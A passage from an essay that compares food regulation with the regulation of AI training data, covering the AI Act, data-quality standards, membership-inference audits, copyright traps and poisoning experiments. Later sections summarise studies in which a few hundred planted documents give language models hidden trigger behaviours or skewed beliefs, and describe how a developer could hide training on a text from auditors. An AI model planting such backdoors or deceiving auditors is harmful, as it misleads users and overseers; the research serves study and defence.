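The standards also blocked improvements. Quaker Oats sold farina, a wheat cereal, with added vitamin D. Officials then wrote one standard for plain farina, which allowed no vitamins, and another for enriched farina, which required several that Quaker's product lacked, so it met neither. In 1943 the Supreme Court upheld the standards, although nobody claimed that vitamin D was harmful or that the label was false.

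Writing a standard could take years. The FDA proposed one for peanut butter in 1959, and the main dispute was whether peanuts should make up 87% of the jar, as manufacturers wanted, or 90%. The hearings filled thousands of pages before a court ruled in favor of 90% in 1970.

Meanwhile food companies were developing low-fat and diet products, which the law often forced them to call imitations. A White House conference on nutrition in 1969 urged the government to let such foods onto the market under informative names. In 1973, the year of the voluntary nutrition panel, the FDA ruled that a substitute needed the word "imitation" only if it was nutritionally inferior to the original. Until Congress changed the law in 1990, makers of foods with standardised recipes also did not have to list all their ingredients, on the theory that buyers already knew from the name what was inside.

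Old food standards have been slow to disappear. The 1950 standard for French dressing required at least 35% vegetable oil, which ruled out low-fat versions. In 1998 the industry asked the FDA to revoke it, and the FDA did so in 2022. In July 2025 the agency moved to revoke 52 of its more than 250 remaining standards.

### Additives that their makers judge safe

For additives, Congress required approval before sale. The 1958 amendment bars the FDA from approving any additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. It does not require approval for substances that qualified experts generally recognise as safe (GRAS) for their intended use. Legislators had salt, sugar and vinegar in mind, but they put the exemption into the definition of "food additive", so a GRAS substance is legally not an additive. They also did not require anyone to confirm that the experts agreed.

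The FDA at first gave informal opinions on request. Keller and Heckman's *GRAS Notice Final Rule Summary* (2016), a law firm's memo, describes the voluntary petitions that replaced them in 1972. The agency announced each petition, invited comments, reviewed the evidence and, if satisfied, issued a regulation. This process took so long that it discouraged firms from petitioning, according to the FDA's *Summary* (2016) of its later rule. In 1997 the agency proposed a quicker procedure, which it made final in *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* (2016). A firm decides for itself that a substance is generally recognized as safe. It may then notify the FDA and receive a reply, but it does not have to tell anyone.

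The test is strict on paper. A GRAS substance must meet the same safety standard as an additive, a reasonable certainty of no harm, and the data that establish its safety must be public. Experts seemingly cannot generally recognise a substance as safe if only its maker knows it is in the food. The people who apply the test are also seldom independent. Thomas Neltner and colleagues examined 451 notices that firms had voluntarily submitted to the FDA, and reported in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2013 that every safety judgement came from the manufacturer's staff, a consultancy it had hired, or a panel picked by the manufacturer or consultancy.

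The FDA's own figures appear in the economic analysis for its 2026 proposal, also called *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe*. By March 2025 it had accepted 1,309 notices for evaluation:

| Outcome | Notices |
|---|---|
| FDA had no questions | 961 |
| FDA stopped evaluating at the firm's request | 231 |
| FDA found the basis insufficient | 23 |
| Still pending | 94 |

A firm that expected a bad answer could withdraw its notice and keep selling the substance. Nobody knows how many substances reached the market without any notice. The FDA assumes between 1,000 and 3,000, taking the lower figure from a 2011 study based partly on interviews with the industry. A flavour manufacturers' association has had its own panel clear another 1,740. Firms now rarely use the approval route. The Environmental Working Group, a campaign organisation, counted ten petitions for new additives between 2000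 and 2022, compared with 756 GRAS notices.

These numbers show that the FDA has lost track of what is in food, but they don't show that the food is dangerous. The FDA could not quantify the benefits of reform because it lacked data on illness from such substances. The clearest case of harm came in 2022, when hundreds of people reported falling ill, some with liver damage, after eating a frozen lentil dish. The company traced the illnesses to tara flour, an ingredient for which the FDA had received no petition or notice. Two years later, the agency concluded that tara flour was not GRAS.

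On 10 August 2026 HHS, the health department that includes the FDA, announced a proposal to make notices compulsory. Firms would still judge safety themselves. Henderson (2026) explains in *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notifications for Ingredients Introduced to U.S. Food Supply* that they could also sell a substance before notifying the FDA or while it considered the notice. After accepting a notice, the agency would normally have 180 days to respond. A firm that withdrew its notice would no longer count as having notified the FDA. For substances already on sale, firms could send basic details instead of a full notice, and the FDA would publish these without endorsing them.

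The weak point is *F*, the penalty. According to Gibson Dunn's *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification for Food Substances* (2026), the FDA intends to treat failure to notify as one factor in choosing which substances to review. But the FDA is unlikely to know that it should review a substance nobody has reported. Consumer Reports, quoted by Henderson, complained of a "lack of any real enforcement". The Center for Science in the Public Interest (2026), another consumer group, called the proposal an important step but objected that the FDA still wouldn't have the full safety evidence on chemicals already in food. The group urged New York's governor to sign a state bill that would make firms disclose that evidence.

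The proposal is not yet law. Comments close on 9 December 2026, and firms would have 18 months to comply after a final rule took effect. The law firm AGG expects a significant legal challenge (*Self-GRAS No More?*, 2026). *FDA cites GRAS oversight gaps in push for mandatory notifications, requests comments* (Sherman, 2026) reports that FDA officials repeated in October that the exemption from approval would stay. The FDA puts the cost at about $10.5 million a year, which is little for an industry of that size. A modest reporting duty has therefore taken nearly seventy years to be proposed, and companies have meanwhile developed thousands of recipes that rely on its absence.

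### Quality standards for training data

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, required the training data of high-risk systems to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". No large dataset could meet that standard. The final version, Article 10, requires only that the data be "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", accurate and complete. It also requires developers to record where the data came from and how they cleaned and labelled it, to look for biases and gaps, and to take account of the place and the people the system is for. A hospital in rural Portugal, for example, could reasonably object to a diagnostic system trained only on data from young city dwellers.

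European standards bodies will largely decide how representative training data must be, because a developer that follows their officially recognised standards is presumed to comply with the law. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, found in 2025 that more than half the members of the committee drafting the AI standards worked for companies or consultancies. Engineers from industry know the subject best, but like jam makers setting the minimum fruit content of jam, they are also deciding what their own employers must do.

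Those standards ran late, and the EU postponed the rules. Article 10 was due to apply to most high-risk systems in August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), a Chinese business report on EU enforcement, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products such as medical devices. National authorities will handle much of the enforcement, but by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission their contact point. Article 10 doesn't cover a general-purpose chatbot unless somebody turns it into a high-risk system.

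The ISO/IEC 5259 series, which the international standards bodies began publishing in 2024, deals with measurement. Its parts cover terms, measures of data quality, management requirements, working processes and governance. The measures include accuracy, completeness, balance, diversity and representativeness, and many take the form of ratios. For example, a table that has 970 of the 1,000 entries it should have is 97% complete. The series leaves users to decide whether 97% is good enough. This is like agreeing on how to weigh fruit without saying how much fruit jam must contain. Such agreement is still useful. Britain's public analysts had to settle their methods before their results could count for much in court.

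China has gone furthest in specifying the content. GB/T 45652-2025, in force since 1 November 2025, covers the security of data for pretraining and fine-tuning. Developers must assess sources before collecting from them, filter what they collect, and check samples against set thresholds. A companion standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group, content that violates "core socialist values", includes inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, damaging the country's image and promoting separatism, as well as terrorism and pornography. The other groups cover discrimination, commercial offences such as infringing intellectual property, violations of personal rights such as privacy, and, for some services, inaccurate or unreliable content. Both standards are formally recommendations, but a company that needs official clearance for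 a public chatbot has good reason to follow them.

Unlike food law, the Chinese list covers copied works and private facts. It also puts political dissent under the same heading as terrorist propaganda, so an accurate and well-sourced history of the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests would probably count as an impurity. Congress did something similar on a smaller scale when it declared coconut oil in milk injurious to health. Calling something unsafe gives a political or commercial preference the authority of a laboratory finding, and outsiders can't easily object unless the standard includes a reason for each item.

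### How far the food lessons carry over

Fixed recipes suit products that change slowly. The jam standard has lasted since 1940 with small amendments. Training methods change much faster. In 2023 researchers warned that models trained on other models' output would deteriorate, and a cautious regulator might have capped the share of synthetic data. By the end of 2024 Microsoft had trained its Phi-4 model on a mixture in which synthetic text was the largest part, and the model was unusually good at mathematics for its size. A cap would have forced Microsoft to change the mixture or withhold the model, much as the farina standard did to Quaker. Article 10 and ISO/IEC 5259 avoid this problem by fixing no proportions, but they leave developers and inspectors unsure what would count as a violation.

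The evidence that strict rules would favour established companies is weaker, because nobody has yet imposed a rule strict enough to test it, but the incentives suggest they would. If the law accepted only licensed data, companies that already own archives would start ahead. Adobe trained its Firefly image generator largely on its own large stock-picture library, and advertises it as safe for commercial use. A start-up would have to buy comparable data. But in 2025 a group led by the non-profit EleutherAI assembled eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text, and the small models it trained on part of that text performed about as well as Meta's models of similar size from two years earlier. A small developer could therefore comply with a licensed-data rule, but might fall behind. Law's test of prices and purchases could show whether such a rule informed customers or merely worked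 like the margarine tax.

The clearest warning from food regulation is about letting companies decide whether they are exempt, and the AI Act does this too. As adopted in 2024, it lets a developer conclude that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Article 10 then does not apply. The 2024 text also required the developer to write down its reasons and enter the system in a public database, which is more than American food law requires for a GRAS substance. Where Article 10 does apply, the phrase "to the best extent possible" leaves another judgement to the developer, at least until an inspector asks. The FDA's experience suggests that notifying the regulator matters more than how the exemption is worded. An agency can challenge a poor judgement that it knows about, but the FDA found out about tara flour only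 from sick customers.

Regulators still need definitions. Bred Spred and Leader Brand were similar products, but the government lost the first case and won the second, mainly because Congress had authorised a legal definition of jam between the two cases. A regulator that accused a developer of using "low-quality" data today would have the same problem as the prosecutors in the Bred Spred case. The developer could reply that its data were normal for the industry, and the regulator would have no standard to measure them against.

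A standard of identity also differs from a general purity rule because it controls only what may be sold under a particular name. That may make it the more useful precedent for AI. People can define what a seller must do before calling a model "trained only on licensed data" or "open source", even though nobody can say what all training data should contain. The term "open source" has already caused a dispute like the one over jam. In 2024 the Open Source Initiative, which has long decided what counts as open-source software, published a definition for AI. It requires developers to describe their training data in detail but lets them withhold data they cannot legally share. Some programmers objected that nobody can rebuild a model without its data. Meta, which had been calling its Llama models open source although their licence restricts some uses, rejected the definition as too narrow.

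## Laboratory tests: finding an adulterant in food and a source in a model

A legal definition of jam helps a prosecutor only if somebody can show that a jar fails to meet it. Food law became enforceable once chemists could show this by testing a sample from an ordinary shop, without the seller's help. Hassall, for example, found chicory in a packet of coffee using only a microscope.

### What food tests detect

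Microscopy works on anything that keeps its structure. For instance, starch grains from potatoes, wheat and arrowroot have different shapes, so an analyst can recognise cheap flour in an expensive powder. Microscopy cannot detect water added to milk.

DNA tests identify species. The analyst extracts DNA from the sample, makes millions of copies of a short stretch that differs between species, and compares it with a library of known sequences. Irish officials found horse in beef burgers this way in 2013. The method also suits fish, because skinless white fillets look much alike. Cruse, in *Food Fraud and the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*, cites a survey by the campaign group Oceana in which 87% of snapper and 59% of tuna was mislabelled. Oceana favoured fish that sellers were known to swap, so these rates do not apply to fish in general. DNA tests also measure quantities poorly, and refined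 oil and sugar contain hardly any DNA to test.

For added sugar, analysts can use carbon isotopes. Cane and maize absorb carbon dioxide by a different chemical route from most of the flowers that bees visit, and their sugar ends up with slightly more carbon-13, a heavy form of carbon. On the scale that laboratories use, honey typically scores about −25 and cane or maize syrup about −10. The analyst measures the whole honey and also the small amount of protein in it, which comes from the bees and pollen and keeps its original value when somebody adds syrup. The share of syrup is then roughly

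(honey − protein) ÷ (syrup − protein)

If the protein scores −25 and the honey −22, the share is 3 ÷ 15, or 20%. Fraudsters responded by switching to rice and beet syrup, whose carbon resembles honey's, so laboratories had to develop further tests.

### Melamine

Dairies have long estimated the protein in milk from its nitrogen, because this is easier than measuring protein directly. In the traditional method, a laboratory breaks the sample down in hot acid, measures the nitrogen and multiplies by 6.38, since milk protein is a little under 16% nitrogen. The calculation assumes that all the nitrogen came from protein.

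Melamine, an industrial chemical used in plastics, is about two thirds nitrogen by weight. Suppose a trader has milk with 30 g of protein per litre and adds one part of water to nine parts of milk. The protein falls to 27 g per litre, so the trader has to make the test find another 3 g:

- 3 g of protein ÷ 6.38 = 0.47 g of nitrogen
- 0.47 g of nitrogen ÷ 0.667 = 0.7 g of melamine

Each gram of melamine registers as more than four grams of protein, so adding 0.7 g to each litre brings the protein reading back to 30.

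In 2007 many American dogs and cats died after eating Chinese pet food that contained melamine and a related chemical, which together form crystals that damage the kidneys. Despite this warning, melamine turned up in Chinese infant formula the following year. By Cruse's figures, 300,000 babies fell ill and six died.

The nitrogen test, which estimates protein from nitrogen content, had worked for generations on milk that nobody had tampered with. It failed when sellers knew how it worked and buyers paid according to the result, because sellers could raise the reading with melamine instead of protein. Tests that measure a proxy encourage this kind of cheating. Laboratories can now look for melamine itself, but that will not detect other nitrogen-rich powders. Separating the protein from everything else before measuring the nitrogen is safer but takes longer.

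### Testing a model for one document

An inspector who has a finished model, but not its training data, can try membership inference. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Run the document through the model and record the probability, *p*, that the model assigned to each successive token (a word or word fragment).
2. Calculate the average loss, −(1/*n*) × Σ log *p*, where *n* is the number of tokens. A low loss means that the text was easy to predict.
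3. Correct for text that is easy to predict anyway, such as a nursery rhyme or a standard copyright notice. One correction compares the loss with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink the text. Another compares it with the loss of a reference model that did not train on the document.
4. Declare the document a "member" of the training data if the corrected score passes a threshold.

Researchers usually summarise the results as an AUC, which is the chance that the test rates a randomly chosen member as more likely to be in the training data than a randomly chosen non-member. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect test has 1.

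*LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) found a flaw in some promising early results. The developers of one leading test had used old Wikipedia articles as members and articles written after the model's training as non-members, and got an AUC close to 0.7. When Maini's team drew both groups from the same period, the AUC fell to about 0.5. The team then replaced the members with old articles that the model had never seen, and the AUC went back up to 0.7. The test had been detecting the age of the articles, much as the dairies had been measuring nitrogen.

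In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) also found that such tests barely beat guessing in most settings, on models with up to 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They attributed this to large training sets, few passes through the data, and overlap between the texts that were in the training set and those that were not.

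Even the strongest tests have had limited success. They compare a model with many reference models, some trained on the document and some not, and few researchers can afford to train those. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 of them for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, but the AUC stayed just below 0.7 under normal training conditions. For one small model, it rose from 0.62 to 0.74 when they halved the data and trained on it twice. Repetition makes documents easier to detect, but developers commonly remove duplicates before training.

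*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) came closest to a controlled trial. The team used OLMo 2 1B, a small model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its training data and the order in which the model received it. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining with 7,814 documents inserted. Each document was chosen at random from a pair similar in source, length and difficulty. The reference was the institute's own model, trained on the same data without the insertions.

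Training on a document a single time made each of its tokens about 2% more probable on average. But scientific papers that nobody had inserted also became about 4% more probable, because the model had trained on similar papers. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of documents outside the training data, the team's main test detected only 3.8% of the inserted documents. A refined score detected 8.8%, or 31.4% with a separate threshold for each type of source.

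Suppose an inspector checks 1,000 documents, of which 100 were in the training data. At a detection rate of 3.8%, the test flags about four of those 100 and nine of the other 900, so about seven in ten of its accusations are false. A real inspector would do worse, because nobody outside the laboratory has a second model trained on the same data except for the disputed documents. The test works better on documents that are repeated in the training data, and it caught most of the papers that the team had inserted between four and eight times.

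*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 tests on the OLMo 2 family without such a twin. The best two averaged an AUC of 0.68, and one of them was the old comparison with a compression program. Curated maths problems were much easier to detect than other material. All the tests that needed no labelled examples were sensitive to differences between the members and the non-members. When the team deliberately mismatched the two groups, AUCs moved by as much as 0.42, enough to make a worthless test look excellent.

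*Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (Nik Khah, 2026) used exact counts of how often sentences appeared in public training sets. Models assigned a higher probability to a sentence's original wording, but the margin was the same whether the sentence had appeared once or a hundred times. The writer's choice of words therefore explains the margin better than memorization does.

### Testing for a whole collection

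Weak evidence about single documents can add up. The random variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of documents, so averaging 100 scores leaves only a tenth of the noise. Writers and publishers usually complain about whole books or archives anyway. Maini and colleagues proposed a method called dataset inference for such cases:

1. The owner supplies published texts that the developer may have used, and unpublished texts of the same kind, such as drafts, that it cannot have used.
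2. An examiner runs many membership tests on half of each set and works out which of them separate the two sets.
3. The examiner applies that combination of tests to the remaining halves.
4. A statistical test shows how likely a gap of that size would be if the developer had used neither set.

With about 1,000 texts, the method detected training data in every part of the Pile, a large public collection, and produced no false positives. Banaei and colleagues needed 13 matched pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a collection, or 14 if they used a reference model trained by the same recipe on the same data in a different order. They needed 87 when the reference was the publicly released version from before the final training stage. Most commercial developers publish neither the recipe nor the earlier version.

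The weak point is the unpublished texts used for comparison. A novelist's drafts are rougher than the printed book, so a model may predict the book more easily even if it never trained on it. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tested three collection-level methods on benchmarks, the question sets that developers use to compare models. Benchmark scores mean little if the questions were in the training data. Across 25 models, the methods were right in 201 of 335 trials, or 60%. Dataset inference did well when the comparison texts matched the texts being tested, but gave false alarms when they did not. A second method, which generates artificial comparison texts, had too little material. A third measures whether showing the model some sample questions makes the others easier to predict. In one experiment it flagged every set, including all those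 the models had not been trained on. The team concluded that statistics cannot yet replace open records of where data came from.

*Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) describes a way round the problem for some kinds of data. Code and technical forums are full of random strings, such as shortened web addresses and the long codes that software computes to identify files. An examiner can generate any number of fake strings by the same rules. A model that wasn't trained on the real strings should not rate them as more probable than the fakes. The method needs no drafts, and it gave no false positives in the team's tests on open models. But a novel or a newspaper archive may contain few such strings or none.

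All these methods require the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services do not reveal in full, so even a test of the finished model may need the developer's cooperation. Maini's team therefore assumed that a trusted third party, such as a law enforcement agency, would obtain the probabilities from the developer.

### Completing a text that was not in the data

A more intuitive test is to give the model the first half of a passage and see whether it produces the second half word for word. A long, distinctive match is very unlikely to be chance. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested what such a match proves. They trained models of several sizes and collected the 50-token passages that each could complete, more than 150,000 for the 1.6-billion-parameter model. They then deleted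 every exact copy of those passages from the training data and retrained the models from scratch.

The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages. In every case the team checked, the data still contained a near-duplicate, such as a copy with different punctuation or a changed word. When the team also deleted anything that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage, the figure dropped to about 1%, and the remaining completions were mostly predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. A match is therefore good evidence that some version of a text was in the data, but it does not show which version.

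The second half of the study is more worrying for inspectors. The team took recent texts, including an excerpt from a New York Times article, and made up to 2,000 garbled versions of each by replacing tokens at random or changing the case of letters. No garbled version shared a long run of tokens with the original. After a little fine-tuning on the garbled versions, several models could reproduce the original. A dishonest developer could do the same and truthfully report that a search of its data for the article found nothing. Shen and colleagues warn that even an inspector with full access to the data could be fooled by relying on a simple text search.

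### Planted markers

Mapmakers sometimes add a street that does not exist so they can tell when someone has copied their map. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to books. The researchers inserted made-up sequences into thousands of out-of-copyright books, which were included in the training data of a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Sequences of 100 tokens, each repeated 1,000 times in its book, were detectable with an AUC of 0.75. Short and medium-length sequences repeated 100 times were not detectable.

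The books averaged 98,000 tokens, so a trap that worked added about as much text as the book itself. That would be impractical in a printed novel, but a website could hide the added text from human readers. Developers may also remove repeated sequences when they clean their data, even if they aren't looking for traps. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) suggests varying the wording of each copy to avoid this, but concedes that a determined developer could still find and delete the traps.

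Food regulators have had a much worse experience with a removable marker. Spain required importers of industrial rapeseed oil to add aniline, a toxic chemical, so that nobody would sell it as food. In 1981 traders tried to refine the aniline out and sold the oil for cooking, some of it as olive oil. The refining seems to have made the oil more dangerous. Cruse gives the toll as 1,200 deaths and 25,000 people in hospital.

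Newer methods hide the marker in the choice of words. In *STAMP Your Content* (Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi, 2025), a language model rewords a text several times, each time using a different secret key that makes certain words slightly more likely. The owner publishes one version and keeps the rest private. If a model consistently predicts the published version better than the private ones, it probably trained on it. The method detected four sets of test questions that had each appeared once and made up less than 0.001% of the training data. However, that data was only 6.7 billion tokens, and a full pretraining set may be hundreds of times larger. Owners also have to publish a machine's rewording of their work, which may suit exam questions but not poetry.

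*Leave No TRACE* (2025) reworks a dataset in a similar way but does not need token probabilities. It looks for traces of the secret key in the model's output, so the dataset's owner can run the test as an ordinary customer. Marking about half of the data was enough. The experiments covered fine-tuning, where each document has far more influence than in pretraining. The signal is also weaker when answers are short or leave little choice of words. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) reports an AUC above 0.86 even after all the marked text has been paraphrased. That figure needs confirmation because the paper derives its detection rates from earlier studies.

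An owner has to plant any of these markers before publication, so they can protect future articles but came too late for the books already in pirate libraries.

### Proof from the developer

Cryptography could in principle let a developer prove what it trained on without revealing the data. Before training, the developer would publish a hash of the data, a short code that changes if any character in the data changes. It would then publish a mathematical proof that every training step used only data matching the hash. Shen and colleagues list this as a research direction, along with secure chips that certify which program ran on which data.

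The proofs still take far too long for large models. In 2024 Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues proved the training of an image classifier with 10 million parameters, which took about 15 minutes per training step. The stage of OLMo 2 1B's training that Banaei's team repeated had 23,852 steps. At that rate, proving them would take about eight months, but each step would take longer because OLMo 2 1B is a hundred times larger than the classifier and handles far more data per step.

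Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed a check that takes less computation in 2021. The developer saves copies of the model throughout training, and an inspector repeats a few of the steps to see whether they lead from one copy to the next. Two years later, a team that included several of the same researchers showed that a developer could forge such a record. The inspector also needs access to the training data to repeat the steps.

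Even a perfect proof would show only that the model was trained on a particular set of files. It would not show that the developer had a licence for them or that they were free of garbled news articles, so somebody would still have to examine the data.

### Composition and history

Food analysts face a similar limit when the law concerns how a food was produced. No routine laboratory test shows whether a hen went outdoors, so inspectors of free-range eggs visit farms and check the paperwork. Many questions about training data also can't be answered by testing the product. No test of Claude, for example, could have shown that Anthropic's books were pirated. Shen and colleagues say that querying a model also can't reveal how much the workers who labelled its data were paid.

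A food analyst can often settle a question about milk's composition by testing a single carton. An inspector with a model, its token probabilities and a well-matched set of comparison texts may be able to show that a developer probably used a large archive that it denies using. That evidence could justify demanding the developer's records, if the law allows it, but the inspector would usually need those records to settle the question.

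## Controlled experiments: how much contamination does harm

Finding borax in butter does not show that the amount would hurt anyone. When Harvey Wiley was campaigning for a federal food law, chemists could detect most preservatives, but hardly anyone had tested their effects on the people who ate them. In 1902 Congress gave Wiley's bureau $5,000 to study those effects.

### Wiley's volunteers

Wiley recruited twelve healthy young men, mostly clerks at the Department of Agriculture, and fed them free meals in the bureau's basement. They promised to eat nothing elsewhere. Staff weighed their food, recorded their weight, temperature and pulse, and collected their urine and faeces. Newspapers called them the Poison Squad. By 1907 Wiley had tested borax, salicylic acid, sulphites, formaldehyde and sodium benzoate, among other substances.

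In the borax trial, each man ate plain food for some days, then took borax or boric acid in doses that rose from half a gram a day to several grams, and finally went back to plain food. Wiley first hid the preservative in the butter, but the men guessed where it was and stopped eating butter, so he switched to capsules. At the higher doses, the men lost their appetites and complained of headaches and stomach pains. Wiley concluded that even half a gram a day was too much for regular consumption.

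This design compares each man with himself, which controls for differences between the men but not for anything that changed for all of them at once. No second group ate the same dinners with empty capsules, so a cold going round the dining room or the expectation of being poisoned could have caused the headaches. The conclusion about half a gram was the least secure, because the symptoms were clear only at larger doses.

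Sodium benzoate, which many manufacturers put in ketchup, caused the biggest fight. Wiley thought it was harmful. In 1908 President Roosevelt appointed a board of scientists to check, led by Ira Remsen, the president of Johns Hopkins University. Three of its members ran their own feeding trials. The board reported in 1909 that up to half a gram a day did no harm and that as much as four grams did not damage general health. Officials then allowed benzoate if the label stated the amount. Wiley accused the board of serving the manufacturers and left the government in 1912.

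Both sides had tested only a few healthy men, for a few months at most, so neither could say much about the effects on children, sick people or anyone who ate the preservatives for a lifetime. American law now allows benzoate, generally up to 0.1% of a food, but does not allow borax.

### Zero tolerance and tolerated insects

The Delaney clause, which Congress passed in 1958, bans food additives that cause cancer, however small the amount. Congress did not set a permitted dose because scientists at the time could not identify a safe dose of a carcinogen.

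A rule of zero grew stricter as laboratories learned to detect smaller traces and smaller risks. In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that a matching clause for colours allowed no exceptions. One of the dyes in the case, Orange No. 17, carried an estimated lifetime cancer risk of one in 19 billion, or fewer than one expected case if everyone then alive had used it. In January 2025 the FDA withdrew its approval of Red No. 3 in food because the dye caused tumours in male rats, although the agency said the mechanism did not occur in humans.

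The FDA publishes tolerances for natural defects. It will act against peanut butter that averages 30 or more insect fragments per 100 grams, so a 500-gram jar can contain more than a hundred and stay within the limit. The agency reasons that nobody can grow peanuts without insects and that the fragments are unpleasant but harmless. But manufacturers may not treat the tolerance as an allowance, and it is illegal for them to blend a batch that exceeds it with clean peanut butter, even if the mixture would pass.

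Tolerances of this kind are based on the assumptions that harm depends on concentration and that adding clean material therefore makes a mixture safer. Neither assumption holds reliably for training data.

### Counting documents

A language model is in some ways a better experimental subject than a human volunteer in a food trial. Researchers can train it twice on data that differ in only one respect, then repeat the experiment to see how much the results vary by chance. The main constraint is cost, so most of these experiments use models far smaller than commercial ones.

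For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data to make the models produce gibberish in response to a certain phrase. The larger models were trained on proportionally more clean text, so the planted documents should have affected them less if concentration mattered.

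Planting 100 documents did not work in any of the models, but planting 250 worked in all of them. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training data and 0.00016% of the largest's. Under a tolerance of one planted token in 100,000, the first dataset would have failed and the second would have passed, although both models ended up with the same fault. In fine-tuning, too, the number of planted examples mattered much more than their share, even when the team increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The team suspects that a model needs a certain number of training steps on the planted material, regardless of how many other steps come in between.

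These were simple behaviours, and further training on clean data gradually weakened one of them. Souly and colleagues did not test whether they would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that a planted behaviour could survive such training, though it was much weaker in single runs with less planted material.

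Other kinds of harm do depend on the share of the data that is contaminated. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted comments that favoured one of two rival names and measured how often the model preferred that name. In their smallest model, the preference rose by 18.6 percentage points when the comments made up 0.1% of the data, by 9.5 points at 0.01% and by 3.0 points at 0.001%. After later training on sample answers, about 40% of the effect remained in the smallest model, and less than 15% remained in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

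False medical claims can also do damage when they make up a very small share of the training data. In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Daniel Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of a model's training tokens with false claims about vaccines, which took about 2,000 articles. Harmful answers increased by a modest 4.8%, but the contaminated models scored as well as clean ones on the standard medical benchmarks, so a hospital relying on those scores would not have noticed.

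For general quality, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse a model predicts clean text after training on partly corrupted text. Their results roughly fitted

Δ ≈ *C* × *ε*^*a*

where Δ is the relative loss of quality, *ε* the share of corrupted text, and *C* and *a* are constants fitted to each set of runs. The exponent decides how much a clean-up achieves. If *a* were 2, cutting the bad share to a hundredth would cut the damage to a ten-thousandth. If it were 0.5, the same clean-up would leave a tenth of the damage. Halder and colleagues proved that under the usual smooth assumptions *a* should be 2, but their fitted values were not whole numbers and changed with the model's size and the length of training. They suggest that rare but informative examples are responsible. A regulator therefore could not take a limit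 from one model and apply it to another.

A percentage limit makes sense for filler, spam and slanted opinion. It would do little against planted material whose effect depends on the number of documents rather than their share of the data. An inspector who samples a few thousand documents is unlikely to find any of 250 planted among hundreds of millions.

### Removing some bad data and keeping some

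The obvious remedy is to remove harmful material before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this with text about biology that might help someone make a weapon. Their simplest filter dropped any document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. A more careful version, used for the last stage of training, sent such documents to a small classifier that could keep the harmless ones. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

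The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered data. The filtered models scored no better than chance on one version of a test of hazardous biology, and about as well as the unfiltered model on other subjects. They also withstood fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of material the filter had removed, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards could withstand. But they could still use hazardous facts supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool. No defense the team tried withstood fine-tuning combined with hazardous text in the prompt.

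Toxic language gave the opposite result. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained models with a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. As expected, the raw models became more abusive as the 4chan share rose from 0 to 25%. The team then applied "steering", which shifts some of the model's internal numerical values away from toxicity while it writes. The toxicity scores below run from 0 to 100, where higher means more toxic. A higher loss means the model has become worse at predicting ordinary text.

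| Training data | Steering | Toxicity, first test | Toxicity, second test | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% toxic | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% toxic | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Strong steering made the model trained partly on toxic data the least abusive, but it also damaged that model's general ability the most. The third and fourth rows are a fairer comparison because their losses are similar. In those rows, the model trained partly on toxic data is much better on one test and slightly worse on the other. Training on pairs of better and worse answers, a common way to correct a model, also worked better on the models trained partly on toxic data. The toxic data did little to improve ordinary fine-tuning on sample answers.

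Li and colleagues attribute the benefit to how models store concepts. A model has to represent more concepts than it has separate directions to store them in, so rare concepts overlap with others. If a model has seen little abusive text, pushing it away from abuse also pushes it away from unrelated things. With more examples, the concept becomes more distinct and easier to suppress. The benefit was greatest at about 10% and shrank beyond that. The team warns that developers should find their own figure by experiment.

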